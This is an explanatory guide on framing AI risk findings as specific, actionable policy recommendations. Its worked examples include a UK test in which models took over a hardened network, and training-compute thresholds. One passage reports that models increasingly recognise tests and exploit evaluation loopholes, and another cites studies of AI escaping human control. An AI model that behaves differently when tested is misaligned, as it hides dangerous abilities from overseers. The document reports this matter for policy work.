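# How to frame specific, actionable recommendations about AI risk for policymakers

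## What makes a recommendation about AI specific

Recommendations about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) range from appeals to take the danger seriously to requests that one official apply one rule to one class of AI systems. A specific recommendation states which systems it covers, who should act and what they should do, precisely enough for an outsider to check whether it was carried out. A general recommendation gives a direction, such as "strengthen oversight", but leaves at least one of these details open. Specific recommendations are easier to follow up, but they also give officials more to object to, because the drawbacks of a named measure are easier to see.

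These recommendations come from risk communicators, meaning researchers, advisers and campaigners who explain AI risk to people who must decide about it. They work in a wide range of organisations, including AI companies. On 16 September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations sent a letter on AI safety to the leaders of the US Senate. The signatories included Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies, Public Citizen and the AI safety research group FAR.AI. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI went public that month with fears about their own products.

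A policymaker is anyone with a share in a public decision, including legislators, ministers, their staff, civil servants and regulators. A policymaker can also petition other policymakers. Alex Bores makes law as a member of the New York State Assembly, and he signed the September letter petitioning the federal government.

### Basic terms

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, defines an AI model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generating text. An AI system combines one or more models with other components, such as a chat interface. Anyone drafting a rule has to choose between the two terms. A content filter is often part of the system but not the model, so someone who obtains only the model may not get the filter.

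A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Since the best models of one year are ordinary the next, a legislature that wants to regulate frontier models has to specify which models its law covers. California did this in a law of September 2025. According to *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, by the law firm Orrick (2025), the law covers models that were trained on a broad data set, produce general output and suit a wide range of tasks. They must also exceed a compute threshold, which is a cut-off based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, including those for later fine-tuning.

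An evaluation is a systematic assessment of what a model or system can do, how vulnerable it is or what effects it may have. Testers might check whether a model can find and exploit security holes in a company's network. A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a system from causing harm, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon. An evaluation does not change the system, so a law that requires only evaluations does not oblige a company to fix anything. Many evaluations aim to measure marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what people could already do with existing tools. A model that only repeats what any search engine can find may add very little risk.

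### Findings and recommendations

A finding is a result about an AI system or its effects, together with the conditions under which it was obtained. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release. That finding doesn't settle what a government should do. It could pay for better tests, require companies to monitor their models after release, or hold releases back until the tests improve. A minister could also accept the finding and decide that all three options cost too much. Bengio and colleagues deliberately leave this choice to governments. Their report "does not make specific policy recommendations", and they present it as a common scientific base from which countries can act on their own values.

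Government auditors use a more exact version of the same division. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, builds each finding from four parts: criteria (how things should be), condition (how they are), cause (why the two differ) and effect (the resulting harm) (GAO, 2014). For the finding about tests, the criterion would be that testing before release reveals what a model can do. The condition is that some models behave differently when they recognise a test, and the effect is that a dangerous ability may go undetected. The cause is the least settled part, and the choice of remedy depends on it. Giving testers more time would help if they lack it, but not if models recognise tests however long the testers take.

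GAO has no authority to make agencies adopt its recommendations, even when they have all four parts. According to GAO (2014), the recommendations deserve attention because they rest on reliable data and fully supported findings. Risk communicators also lack this authority. It helps them to present the finding separately from the recommendation, because a policymaker who dislikes the proposed remedy may still accept the evidence and look for a different remedy.

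### Three parts and one test

The best-known general call in the field is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published in May 2023. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and placed that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

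The sentence sets a priority without specifying an action. It treats all AI alike, is addressed to nobody in particular, and includes no measure of success. Observers therefore can't settle whether governments have carried it out. One could cite the summits and safety institutes of the years since as evidence that they have, while another could cite the gap between spending on AI safety and spending on defence as evidence that they haven't.

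This was a deliberate choice and a reasonable one for the statement's purpose. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the preamble, which said that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might "open up discussion". Rival executives, philosophers and pandemic scientists could all sign a sentence about priorities, but some of them would probably have stayed away if it had contained a licensing scheme. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, went further and mentioned guardrails and new institutions, but he did not say who should set them up or what powers they should have.

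Health researchers have studied the same problem in routine instructions with uncontroversial aims. In *Action, actor, context, target, time (AACTT)*, Presseau, McCleary and colleagues (2019) start from a guideline that tells primary care staff to record a blood pressure reading in the medical records of people with diabetes. They then add a place, the primary care clinic, and an occasion, the patient's annual review. The instruction still does not specify whether the doctor, the nurse or the administrator should record the reading. They argue that this omission can undermine both the attempt to change practice and any later measurement of whether the reading was recorded.

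Such gaps are common. Presseau and colleagues cite a review of 67 reports on attempts to change behaviour, in which 69 per cent of the reports clearly specified the action but only five reports gave the action, target, context and time together. These figures do not show that people are more likely to carry out an action when its description is complete. Presseau and colleagues suggest this as a plausible benefit but do not test it.

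For AI the list can be shorter. The actor carries over unchanged, and the measure takes in the action along with its date and setting. The system takes the place of the patient, because a phrase such as "advanced AI" may cover five models or five thousand. Take a sentence of the usual kind: "Government should strengthen oversight of advanced AI." With California's compute threshold for the system, Congress for the actor and an audit for the measure, it could become:

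> By the end of 2027, Congress should pass a law that requires the developer of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations to have an independent auditor test the model before release, and to publish the auditor's report.

In January 2028 anyone could look up whether Congress had passed such a law, and later they could compare the list of newly released models with the list of published reports. But outsiders cannot always tell how many operations a company used, so the law would have to make companies disclose the number. The recommendation also names two actors, Congress and the developer, and the developer has nothing to do until Congress has acted. Presseau and colleagues describe chains of this kind in hospitals, where a policymaker's decision lets an administrator act, which in turn lets a clinician treat a patient. A recommendation to a policymaker has to state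 the first step clearly, because that is the step the policymaker can take.

The longer sentence is much easier to attack. It leaves out models that a company uses only in-house, and it does not specify what the auditor should test for. A critic may also think 10^26 is the wrong number or distrust compute thresholds altogether. People who would gladly have backed "oversight" now have several reasons to refuse. But they can also propose amendments, and if an official agrees to the sentence, others can hold them to it.

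Many real recommendations fall somewhere between the two versions. The letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories to Senators John Thune and Chuck Schumer calls for enforceable government safety standards and mandatory, independent audits of AI models. Once a bill exists, a reader could check whether its audits are mandatory. But the letter doesn't specify which models count as "advanced", which agency should write the standards, or by what date. Readers could also argue at length over whether a given evaluation was "substantive", as the signatories demand. Some of this looseness is understandable, because twenty organisations with different interests had to agree on the text and the Senate was still working on its framework.

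In the same week, Solender reported, Senators Josh Hawley and Blumenthal made a much narrower request when they pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. This is an ask, the one thing someone requests from a particular policymaker at a meeting or in a message. It can be short because the bill already specifies the systems and the measure. Anyone following Congress can also see whether the vote took place.

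### Specific, strong and actionable

How specific a recommendation is doesn't depend on how strong it is, though people often confuse the two. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) proposed that Congress set up a bipartisan commission on AI, described who should sit on it, gave it four questions and allowed six months for a first report. An outsider could check whether nearly all of that had been done, yet the commission itself would impose no duty on any AI company. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence, as Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported. Few demands are stronger, but in that form it is general, because it doesn't define which models are advanced enough to be paused.

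Specific recommendations tend to be demanding, because people who take the trouble to name a measure usually want a substantial one. This makes it hard to tell why an official refused. An official who turns down a precise and demanding proposal may be objecting to how much it would require, and vaguer wording might have won agreement only because it committed the official to less.

A recommendation is actionable when the people it is addressed to have the power to carry it out. In GAO's (2024) outline of its course for auditors, one heading covers being specific and clear, and another covers addressing recommendations to the appropriate parties and making sure that agencies can act on them. A recommendation can be specific without being actionable. For example, the federal centre that evaluates AI models is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which, as Baird points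 out, builds consensus standards and is not a regulator. A letter urging its director to forbid the release of one named model next month would satisfy all three parts of the definition, but the director could not comply. The communicator would do better to ask Congress to give some agency that power.

Sometimes it is unclear who has the power to carry out a recommendation. Nuala O'Connor, a specialist in technology governance, told Newsweek that it was uncertain whether any legal mechanism existed for a federally mandated slowdown of the whole industry. A recommendation for one would need to include creating the mechanism as a first step. Lacking the power to act is different from lacking the will, though the two can look alike from outside. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, signalled in September that the House would take no action on AI before its recess. Asking him for a vote was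 still actionable because he could have arranged one.

### The setting in late 2026

Officials in Washington already know that AI may be dangerous. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 91 per cent of Americans wanted national safety guardrails for AI. Nicole Alvarez, a policy analyst at the Center for American Progress, says in NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) that "the real fight is what governance looks like." That week, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for immediate, decisive action by Congress, while Speaker Johnson called for common sense and left any slowdown to the companies. A legislator who agreed with either of them would still not have known what to put in a bill.

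Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by mid-September, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none had reached the House floor. Three rival bills on frontier models had been proposed by 4 December, when Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, wrote that politicians' vague statements had turned into concrete bill text over the previous few months. The White House has also become more specific. Its AI task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

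With so much text in circulation and little staff time for AI in many lawmakers' offices, another warning that Congress must act gives an official almost nothing to work with. A comment on who should run the tests under a particular bill can go straight to the person drafting that bill. It can also place the communicator on one side of a dispute between sponsors, a risk that a general call mostly avoids. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and three House members, two Democrats and a Republican, are forming a caucus on AI safety. Any bill that has not become law when the old Congress ends will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, with whatever changes they have accepted by then.

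## From a research finding to a recommendation, step by step

Getting from a finding to a recommendation takes seven steps:

1. State the finding with the conditions of the test.
2. Say what harm it bears on and what marginal risk it shows.
3. Find where someone could intervene between a model's training and its use.
4. List the measures that someone could take there.
5. Compare their cost, side effects and feasibility.
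6. Write the recommendation.
7. Say what evidence would change it.

The steps overlap in practice, and trouble at the fifth can send a writer back to the second.

For example, on 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests frontier models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated company network it had built. The result matters for policy but is easy to misuse.

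### The finding and its conditions

The network, called Zero Energy, imitates that of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls than a network the institute used in April, and its builders did not deliberately include a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in model usage. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

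Several conditions limit the conclusions this result supports. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not describe the version OpenAI offers to the public. The network ran automated protection, but Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that no person or AI system was responding to the intrusion. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no login details, but according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), they effectively started where an attacker with a foothold would.

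Other conditions put the models at a disadvantage. They had no internet access, and better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved their results. The institute called the result "a floor, not a ceiling". Leaving out the conditions can therefore mislead in either direction. "AI can hack any company for $168" overstates the finding, but dismissing the finding because of the configuration error would understate it.

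In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) asked whether each study's test measures what its designers wanted to measure, whether it covers the whole of the ability, and whether its results carry over to real use. The same questions help to sort the conditions here. Zero Energy does fairly well on the first, since the models took over a network in which nobody had laid out a route for them. It covers only part of the ability, because the models had one narrow goal and the institute could not test whether they would escape the notice of a security team. It is weakest on the third question, because safeguards and defenders were missing. This weakness is common, as none of the 19 studies that Uuk and colleagues assessed, all of which concern AI systems escaping human control, rated high on that question.

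In July 2025 twenty experts on AI policy argued in the journal *Science* that evidence for AI policy should be credible and actionable. Standards of credibility vary by field. Health officials generally look for randomised trials or observational data, whereas economic policymakers also accept theoretical forecasts. AI policy has no settled standard yet. The group therefore asked developers and outside testers to publish the conditions of their tests, such as how much time and access the testers had, whether the developer paid them and whether they were free to disclose unfavourable results. The institute did well by that measure, since most of the caveats above come from its own report.

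A fair statement of the finding takes two sentences:

> GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a small, hardened test network in all 12 runs, without human help. Its cyber safeguards were off, it started with some internal access, and no security team was defending the network.

### The harm and the marginal risk

The harm at stake is theft or sabotage at organisations that have already taken reasonable care over security. To say how much AI adds to it, a writer needs something to compare it with. The *Science* group tie actionable evidence to this comparison. In their view a focus on marginal risk helps to show which risks are new and how to intervene. (For a recommendation, "actionable" has the other sense, which depends on the recipient's powers.)

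The gain over earlier models is large. In April the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an easier test network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimated that the task would take a person 20 hours. By November GPT-6.2 Astra was finishing a harder network every time.

Zorz points out that the institute did not measure how much the models could help a skilled human attacker, so the gain over such an attacker using ordinary tools is unknown. Some news coverage compared the fastest run, 5 hours and 18 minutes, with the five months it took to create Zero Energy. Thesis9 observes that this compares the time taken to pass a test with the time taken to build one.

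On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. But it added that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the AI tools gave a typical attacker no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers had gained speed, scale and persistence, at lower cost.

The two sources show different ways AI adds to the risk. Criminals already use it to exploit familiar weaknesses faster and more cheaply. Zero Energy provides evidence of a stronger ability, against a well-secured network, but only under laboratory conditions. A writer who misses this difference may ask OpenAI to stop attacks that don't depend on its models. The NCSC attributes much of the fall in attackers' costs to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold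 access.

### Where someone could intervene

Several people make decisions between the training of a model and a break-in. The developer decides whether to train the model and what to train it for. Testers examine it before release. The developer then chooses which safeguards to apply and who may use a version with fewer safeguards. It can also watch accounts for signs of abuse. The company under attack decides how quickly to install security updates, which systems to connect to the internet and whether to pay for a security team.

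The dates of the Zero Energy test show how brief some of these openings are. According to Constantin, the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before the model was public. OpenAI launched it the following week, and the public learned of the result on 1 December. Anyone who relied on the published report would have been too late to make a recommendation about that launch, but could still have recommended a rule for later models.

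The *Science* group argue that AI is often only one step in an attack, so a government can also act on the other steps. Against biological weapons, for example, it could regulate suppliers of the necessary materials as well as AI systems. Better-secured software would help against hackers whether or not they use AI. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, made a similar case in a speech in November, when he traced the danger to vulnerabilities that organisations had tolerated for too long (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

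A recommendation needs evidence about the specific thing it would change. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to connect less to the internet and to install updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). This may well be good advice, but the test only weakly supports reducing internet connections. The models began with a foothold in the network, so the result can't show how well they break in from outside. The NCSC's own observations of real attacks are better evidence for reducing connections. In its next version of the network, the institute plans to test models that start outside separately from those that start with a foothold.

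Writers who skip this step tend to aim the recommendation at whoever was in the headline. Here that would be OpenAI, even where a hospital or a software supplier could do more.

### Listing and comparing the measures

An official is likely to ask why the recommended measure is better than the alternatives, and a writer who has considered only one measure can't answer. At least five measures are worth listing for the Zero Energy finding. The costs in this table are rough judgements, and a real briefing would give figures.

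| Measure | In its favour | Main cost or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Ban public release of any model that takes over Zero Energy | Removes lawful access to the ability | Also removes every harmless use; the test did not cover the public version |
| Give versions with relaxed safeguards only to vetted users | Matches the condition that the institute tested | Delays defenders who need access quickly; users may resell it |
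| Repeat the test with safeguards on and human defenders | Fills the largest gaps in the finding | Does nothing to reduce the risk in the meantime |
| Require important organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet | Protects against attackers with or without AI | Puts the work on many organisations |
| Require security updates within hours | Closes known weaknesses before attackers reach them | Some equipment can't be updated so fast |

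Side effects are easy to miss when a measure sounds protective. In *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that increasingly restrictive models hamper security teams while they are responding to an attack. Cisco sells security products and so has an interest in the matter, but Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has raised a related concern. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported his warning that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A rule that made every version of a model refuse all questions about hacking could widen that gap.

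A measure can be feasible for some organisations but not for others. According to *AI Attacks on OT* (2026), by the industrial systems consultancy Ampyx Cyber, some control systems can't take updates within three days. It is more practical for their owners to connect less equipment to the internet. Without an exception for these owners, a law that required updates within hours would put them in breach from the first day.

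Vetting looks more feasible because OpenAI already does it. Thesis9 reports that the company intends to give the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 only to approved security users, and that it continues to monitor them. OpenAI has also strengthened the ordinary safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to bypass them, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but roughly one request in twelve still got through, and the tests don't show whether the public version could take over a network like Zero Energy.

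### Scoring a proposal

Even with good information on costs, people will rank the measures differently, because they care about different things. One minister may put national security first, while another worries more about privacy or about small firms that can't afford compliance staff.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, July 2026) presents a tool that makes some of these priorities visible. It scores the text of a proposal from 0 to 100 on five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Each goal has a list of topics with fixed weights, 31 in all. Under safety and security, testing requirements carry 25 per cent of the weight, cybersecurity 15 per cent and whistleblower protections 10 per cent.

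The software cuts a proposal into overlapping passages of 200 words. An embedding model then turns each passage and each topic's definition into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each topic, the software keeps the score of the passage closest in meaning to the topic's definition, so a single paragraph on testing counts even in a very long bill. The weights determine how much each topic contributes to a goal's score. The EU's AI Act, for example, scored 61.41 on safety and security and 52.89 on national security.

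The choice of weights can noticeably change a bill's safety score. Suppose a bill scores 70 on testing and 40 on whistleblower protections. In a simple weighted sum, these topics contribute 0.25 × 70 + 0.10 × 40 = 21.5 points. If someone who cared more about whistleblowers swapped the two weights, the contribution would be 0.10 × 70 + 0.25 × 40 = 17 points. The bill would lose 4.5 points even though its text had not changed. That is a sizeable drop, because most of the topic scores that Carvão and colleagues report lie between 40 and 65.

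Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that such choices are value judgements and identify them at three levels. They chose five goals from a longer list and left out others, such as labour. They set the weights partly by judgement. For instance, incident reporting was not very prominent in the policies they analysed, but they took into account that the experts they interviewed strongly supported it. They also chose to score the wording of a proposal rather than its results. The code is public, so anyone who disagrees can change the goals or the weights.

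The tool can't make the comparison in the table above because it doesn't assess whether a measure works. It also doesn't distinguish a clause that requires something from one that forbids it or grants an exemption, so a bill that freed developers from all testing could score well on testing. The scores for different goals are also close together. Twenty policies the team chose as models of safety and security averaged 53.3 on that goal and 54.7 on national security. Carvão and colleagues take this as a sign that the two fields really overlap, though they accept that the method itself may push scores closer together. The tool is more useful for prompting communicators to state their priorities openly than for choosing between a ban and vetting.

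### Three drafts

The following drafts are invented illustrations, each based on the Zero Energy result. The first is too general:

> The government must act urgently to protect the country from AI-powered cyberattacks.

Nothing in this sentence depends on the test. Someone could have written it a year earlier, and it would fit any of the five measures in the table and many others. Like the 2023 statement on extinction risk, it may help put the subject on the agenda, but nobody could check whether a minister had carried it out.

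The next draft has plenty of detail, but more than the evidence allows:

> By 31 March 2027, the government should ban the public release of any AI model that can take over Zero Energy for less than $500, because such a model lets any customer break into a typical British company within a day.

The $500 limit is only a round number above $429, the median cost of a success by GPT-6 Astra. Nothing in the test suggests that a model becomes dangerous at that price. The reason given for the ban also goes beyond the finding in three places. "Any customer" is too broad because the public version has safeguards. "Break into" is inaccurate because the models had a foothold from the start, and "a typical British company" is inaccurate because the test had no cloud services, users or security staff. An official who knew the test could dismiss the whole proposal by pointing to any of these problems.

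A ban might still be the right policy. A minister who feared a severe attack could decide to accept the ban's drawbacks while the evidence was incomplete. But anyone recommending the ban would then have to present it as a precaution and acknowledge that the test had not proved the danger.

The evidence supports a narrower proposal:

> By 30 June 2027, the government should introduce a bill requiring developers of certain AI models to check the identity and the security work of anyone who receives a version with relaxed safeguards. The bill should cover any model that, without human help and with its cyber safeguards off, has taken over Zero Energy or a test network that the AI Security Institute considers equally secure.

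This draft is about as specific as the ban but would require much less. It concerns models without their full safeguards, the kind the institute tested, and contains no claim about the public version or about typical companies. It covers GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra today and would extend to other developers' models if they passed the same test. Other ways to define the systems covered include compute thresholds. The draft also leaves defenders a way to get the more permissive versions, which partly meets Bianco's objection.

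The bill also has weaknesses. Unless it made testing compulsory, a developer could avoid the rule by keeping its model away from the institute. Identity checks won't stop a vetted customer from reselling access, and the NCSC already sees attackers buying access from illegal resellers. And since OpenAI already vets these users, the bill would change little at the one company whose models have passed the test so far. A critic could reasonably ask whether it deserves parliamentary time. A supporter would answer that a company can drop a voluntary practice whenever it likes.

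Some writers avoid these arguments by reporting only the finding. That can be the right choice for a scientist who wants to leave the decision to others. But a writer who wants action then relies on an official to draft the recommendation, and that official may know less about the test and may not notice, for example, that the safeguards were off.

### What evidence would change the recommendation

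The *Science* paper points to if-then rules, which are common in fields such as fiscal and disaster policy. The parties agree in advance how they will respond if certain evidence appears. People who disagree about whether that evidence will appear can still agree on the response.

The most important missing evidence for the vetting proposal is a test of the public version with its safeguards on. If that version also took over Zero Energy in most runs, vetting the users of relaxed versions would not be enough, and the case for limits on general release would be much stronger. If it failed consistently, the proposal could stay as it is. A test with a human security team would also matter, because if the team regularly stopped the models, it would make sense to do more to help organisations afford such teams.

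The proposal would lose most of its value if a model that anyone can download took over Zero Energy. Users can remove such a model's safeguards, and no developer could check who they are. Government would then have to rely mainly on better defences. The institute has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI models, so no one can yet tell from its tests how close that point is. It expects to test other developers' models.

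Without such conditions, a recommendation can remain in place after its evidence is out of date. Uuk and colleagues note that their evidence came from systems available up to mid-2025, which were a generation behind the most capable ones by the time they wrote. Two models solved Zero Energy the first time the institute used it, though it was supposed to remain difficult for some time. A rule tied to one test network would need a review date, perhaps a year after it took effect.

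Opponents can use a list of missing evidence as a reason to wait. The *Science* group recall that the tobacco industry exploited inconclusive studies to hold off regulation. Uuk and colleagues judge the evidence for loss of control to be only "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence rather than the probability of the event, but they too reject weak evidence as grounds for inaction. A communicator can guard against delay by stating what government should do now and attaching the open questions to the review. Under the supported draft, ministers would introduce the bill by June even if the institute had not finished its next round of tests.

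## Naming the AI systems covered

The vetting proposal based on the Zero Energy result covers any model that has taken over that network or an equally secure one. Its drafter could instead have set a compute threshold, listed worrying uses, selected developers by revenue, or named GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The choice determines which models are covered and who does the measuring.

There is no standard wording for naming the AI systems a recommendation covers. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists three competing kinds of definition of frontier AI, based on comparison with today's best models, dangerous capabilities, and training compute. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires officials who review the state's definitions to consider whether developers can know before training that the law will apply to them, how complicated it is to decide, and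 whether outsiders can verify the answer.

| Basis | What someone must measure | Who can measure it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used in training | The developer; cloud providers can check part of it | Misses efficient models and ability added after training |
| Tested capability | Performance on a set test | The developer, or a testing body with access | Comes after training; may understate what the model can do |
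| Use | The task and the people it affects | The organisation using the system and its regulator | Malicious users hide what they do; some harms precede any declared use |
| Developer size or spending | Revenue, or the cost of training | Accountants and tax authorities | Misses small firms with powerful models |
| Model name | Only which model it is | Usually anyone | Goes out of date with the next version or a modified copy |

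### Counting training compute

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and its training tokens are the fragments of text or other data it learns from. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic again. That comes to six operations per parameter per token, which gives the usual approximation

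C = 6ND

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That puts it above a threshold of 10^25 and below one of 10^26.

N is easy to get wrong because many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N should count only those. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them per token and trains on the same 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 4.5 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds. Entering the full trillion would give 9 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model above the lower threshold.

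The formula also leaves out training done after the main run. California counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other "material modifications" towards its threshold, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The 400-billion-parameter model would pass California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP if its later training used more than 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A recommendation that gives a threshold should therefore specify which training counts towards it.

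Compute does well on California's first criterion, because a developer chooses N and D before training starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* argues that compute is the best available way to pick out models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and outsiders can verify it. But verifying it can be difficult. Companies may not track their exact training compute, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out, and they could claim that they had spread it across several models. Outsiders who want to use 6ND also need N and D, which leading developers often keep secret.

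### The European and American thresholds

All providers of general-purpose models in the EU have transparency and copyright duties under the AI Act. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also manage that risk. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, an official text that includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, though its provider can try to rebut the presumption.

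The EU's test is mainly about capability, with compute as a proxy. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that only one of the criteria for the Commission's decision concerns compute. The Commission can therefore designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could do this for ESM3, a biology model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold.

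These rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

An executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the order as revoked and the EU threshold as in force. California law still uses the 10^26 figure and puts its heaviest duties on developers that exceed it and also have annual revenues above $500 million (National Law Review). A recommendation that Congress "keep" the federal reporting threshold would refer to a rule that no longer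 exists.

A tenfold change in the compute threshold greatly changes the number of companies affected. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2024) put the cost of a training run at roughly $10 million for 10^25 FLOP and $100 million for 10^26, and predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more models than it expected. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months.

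### Checking one number against another

Some proposals contain two compute thresholds in different units. FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP per second measures how fast it is done. Dividing the first threshold by the second gives the time a computer running at the second would take to reach the first.

ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs UK lawmakers, proposed three kinds of licence in 2025. Its policy adviser leticiagarcia (2025) described them in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. A training licence would cover models above 10^25 FLOP, a compute licence would cover cloud providers above 10^17 FLOP per second, and an application licence would cover developers who build on a licensed model in ways that enhance its capabilities.

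A computing cluster running at 10^17 FLOP per second would take 10^25 ÷ 10^17 = 10^8 seconds to reach the training threshold. That is about 3.2 years at full use, or nearly eight years at a more realistic 40 per cent. No company would train a frontier model that slowly, so one of the numbers looks at first like a mistake.

But the two thresholds are for different licences. The training licence is for the developer of a large model. The compute licence would make cloud providers track their hardware and check who their customers are. There is a case for requiring it well below the scale of a frontier training run, because a customer could rent from several providers at once. If a hundred providers at the 10^17 FLOP/s threshold pooled their machines perfectly, they could reach 10^25 FLOP in under 12 days.

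The sum doesn't settle whether 10^17 FLOP per second is a sensible starting threshold. Roughly a hundred of the leading AI chips of 2023 would reach it, so the duty would cover quite small cloud businesses. The revoked US order set its reporting threshold for computing clusters at 10^20 FLOP per second, according to Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. A cluster of that size could reach 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours. ControlAI's short description also leaves open whether the limit applies to a provider's whole business or to each cluster. A legislator's staff could reasonably ask about that and about the thousandfold gap between the two thresholds.

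### Why compute thresholds age

A fixed compute threshold gradually stops covering the kind of models its drafters had in mind, mostly because algorithms improve. Suppose better methods each year halve the compute needed for a given ability. A model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in 2026 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2029, and in 2030 it would fall below the EU's threshold with the same abilities.

Developers can also copy an ability for much less than it cost to create. In distillation, they train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model picks up much of its skill. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that the resulting model may fall below regulatory thresholds. Fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in its original training, so a rule that counted only the fine-tuning compute would almost never cover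 a fine-tuned model.

The training compute total excludes compute spent at run time, when people use the model. A model can do better by reasoning longer, or by attempting a problem many times and keeping the best answer. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. If the 400-billion-parameter model writes 100,000 tokens on a hard problem instead of 1,000, the compute for that answer rises a hundredfold, while the model's training total stays at 3.6 × 10^25 operations. None of the EU, US and UK regimes that Ansari compared counts run-time compute.

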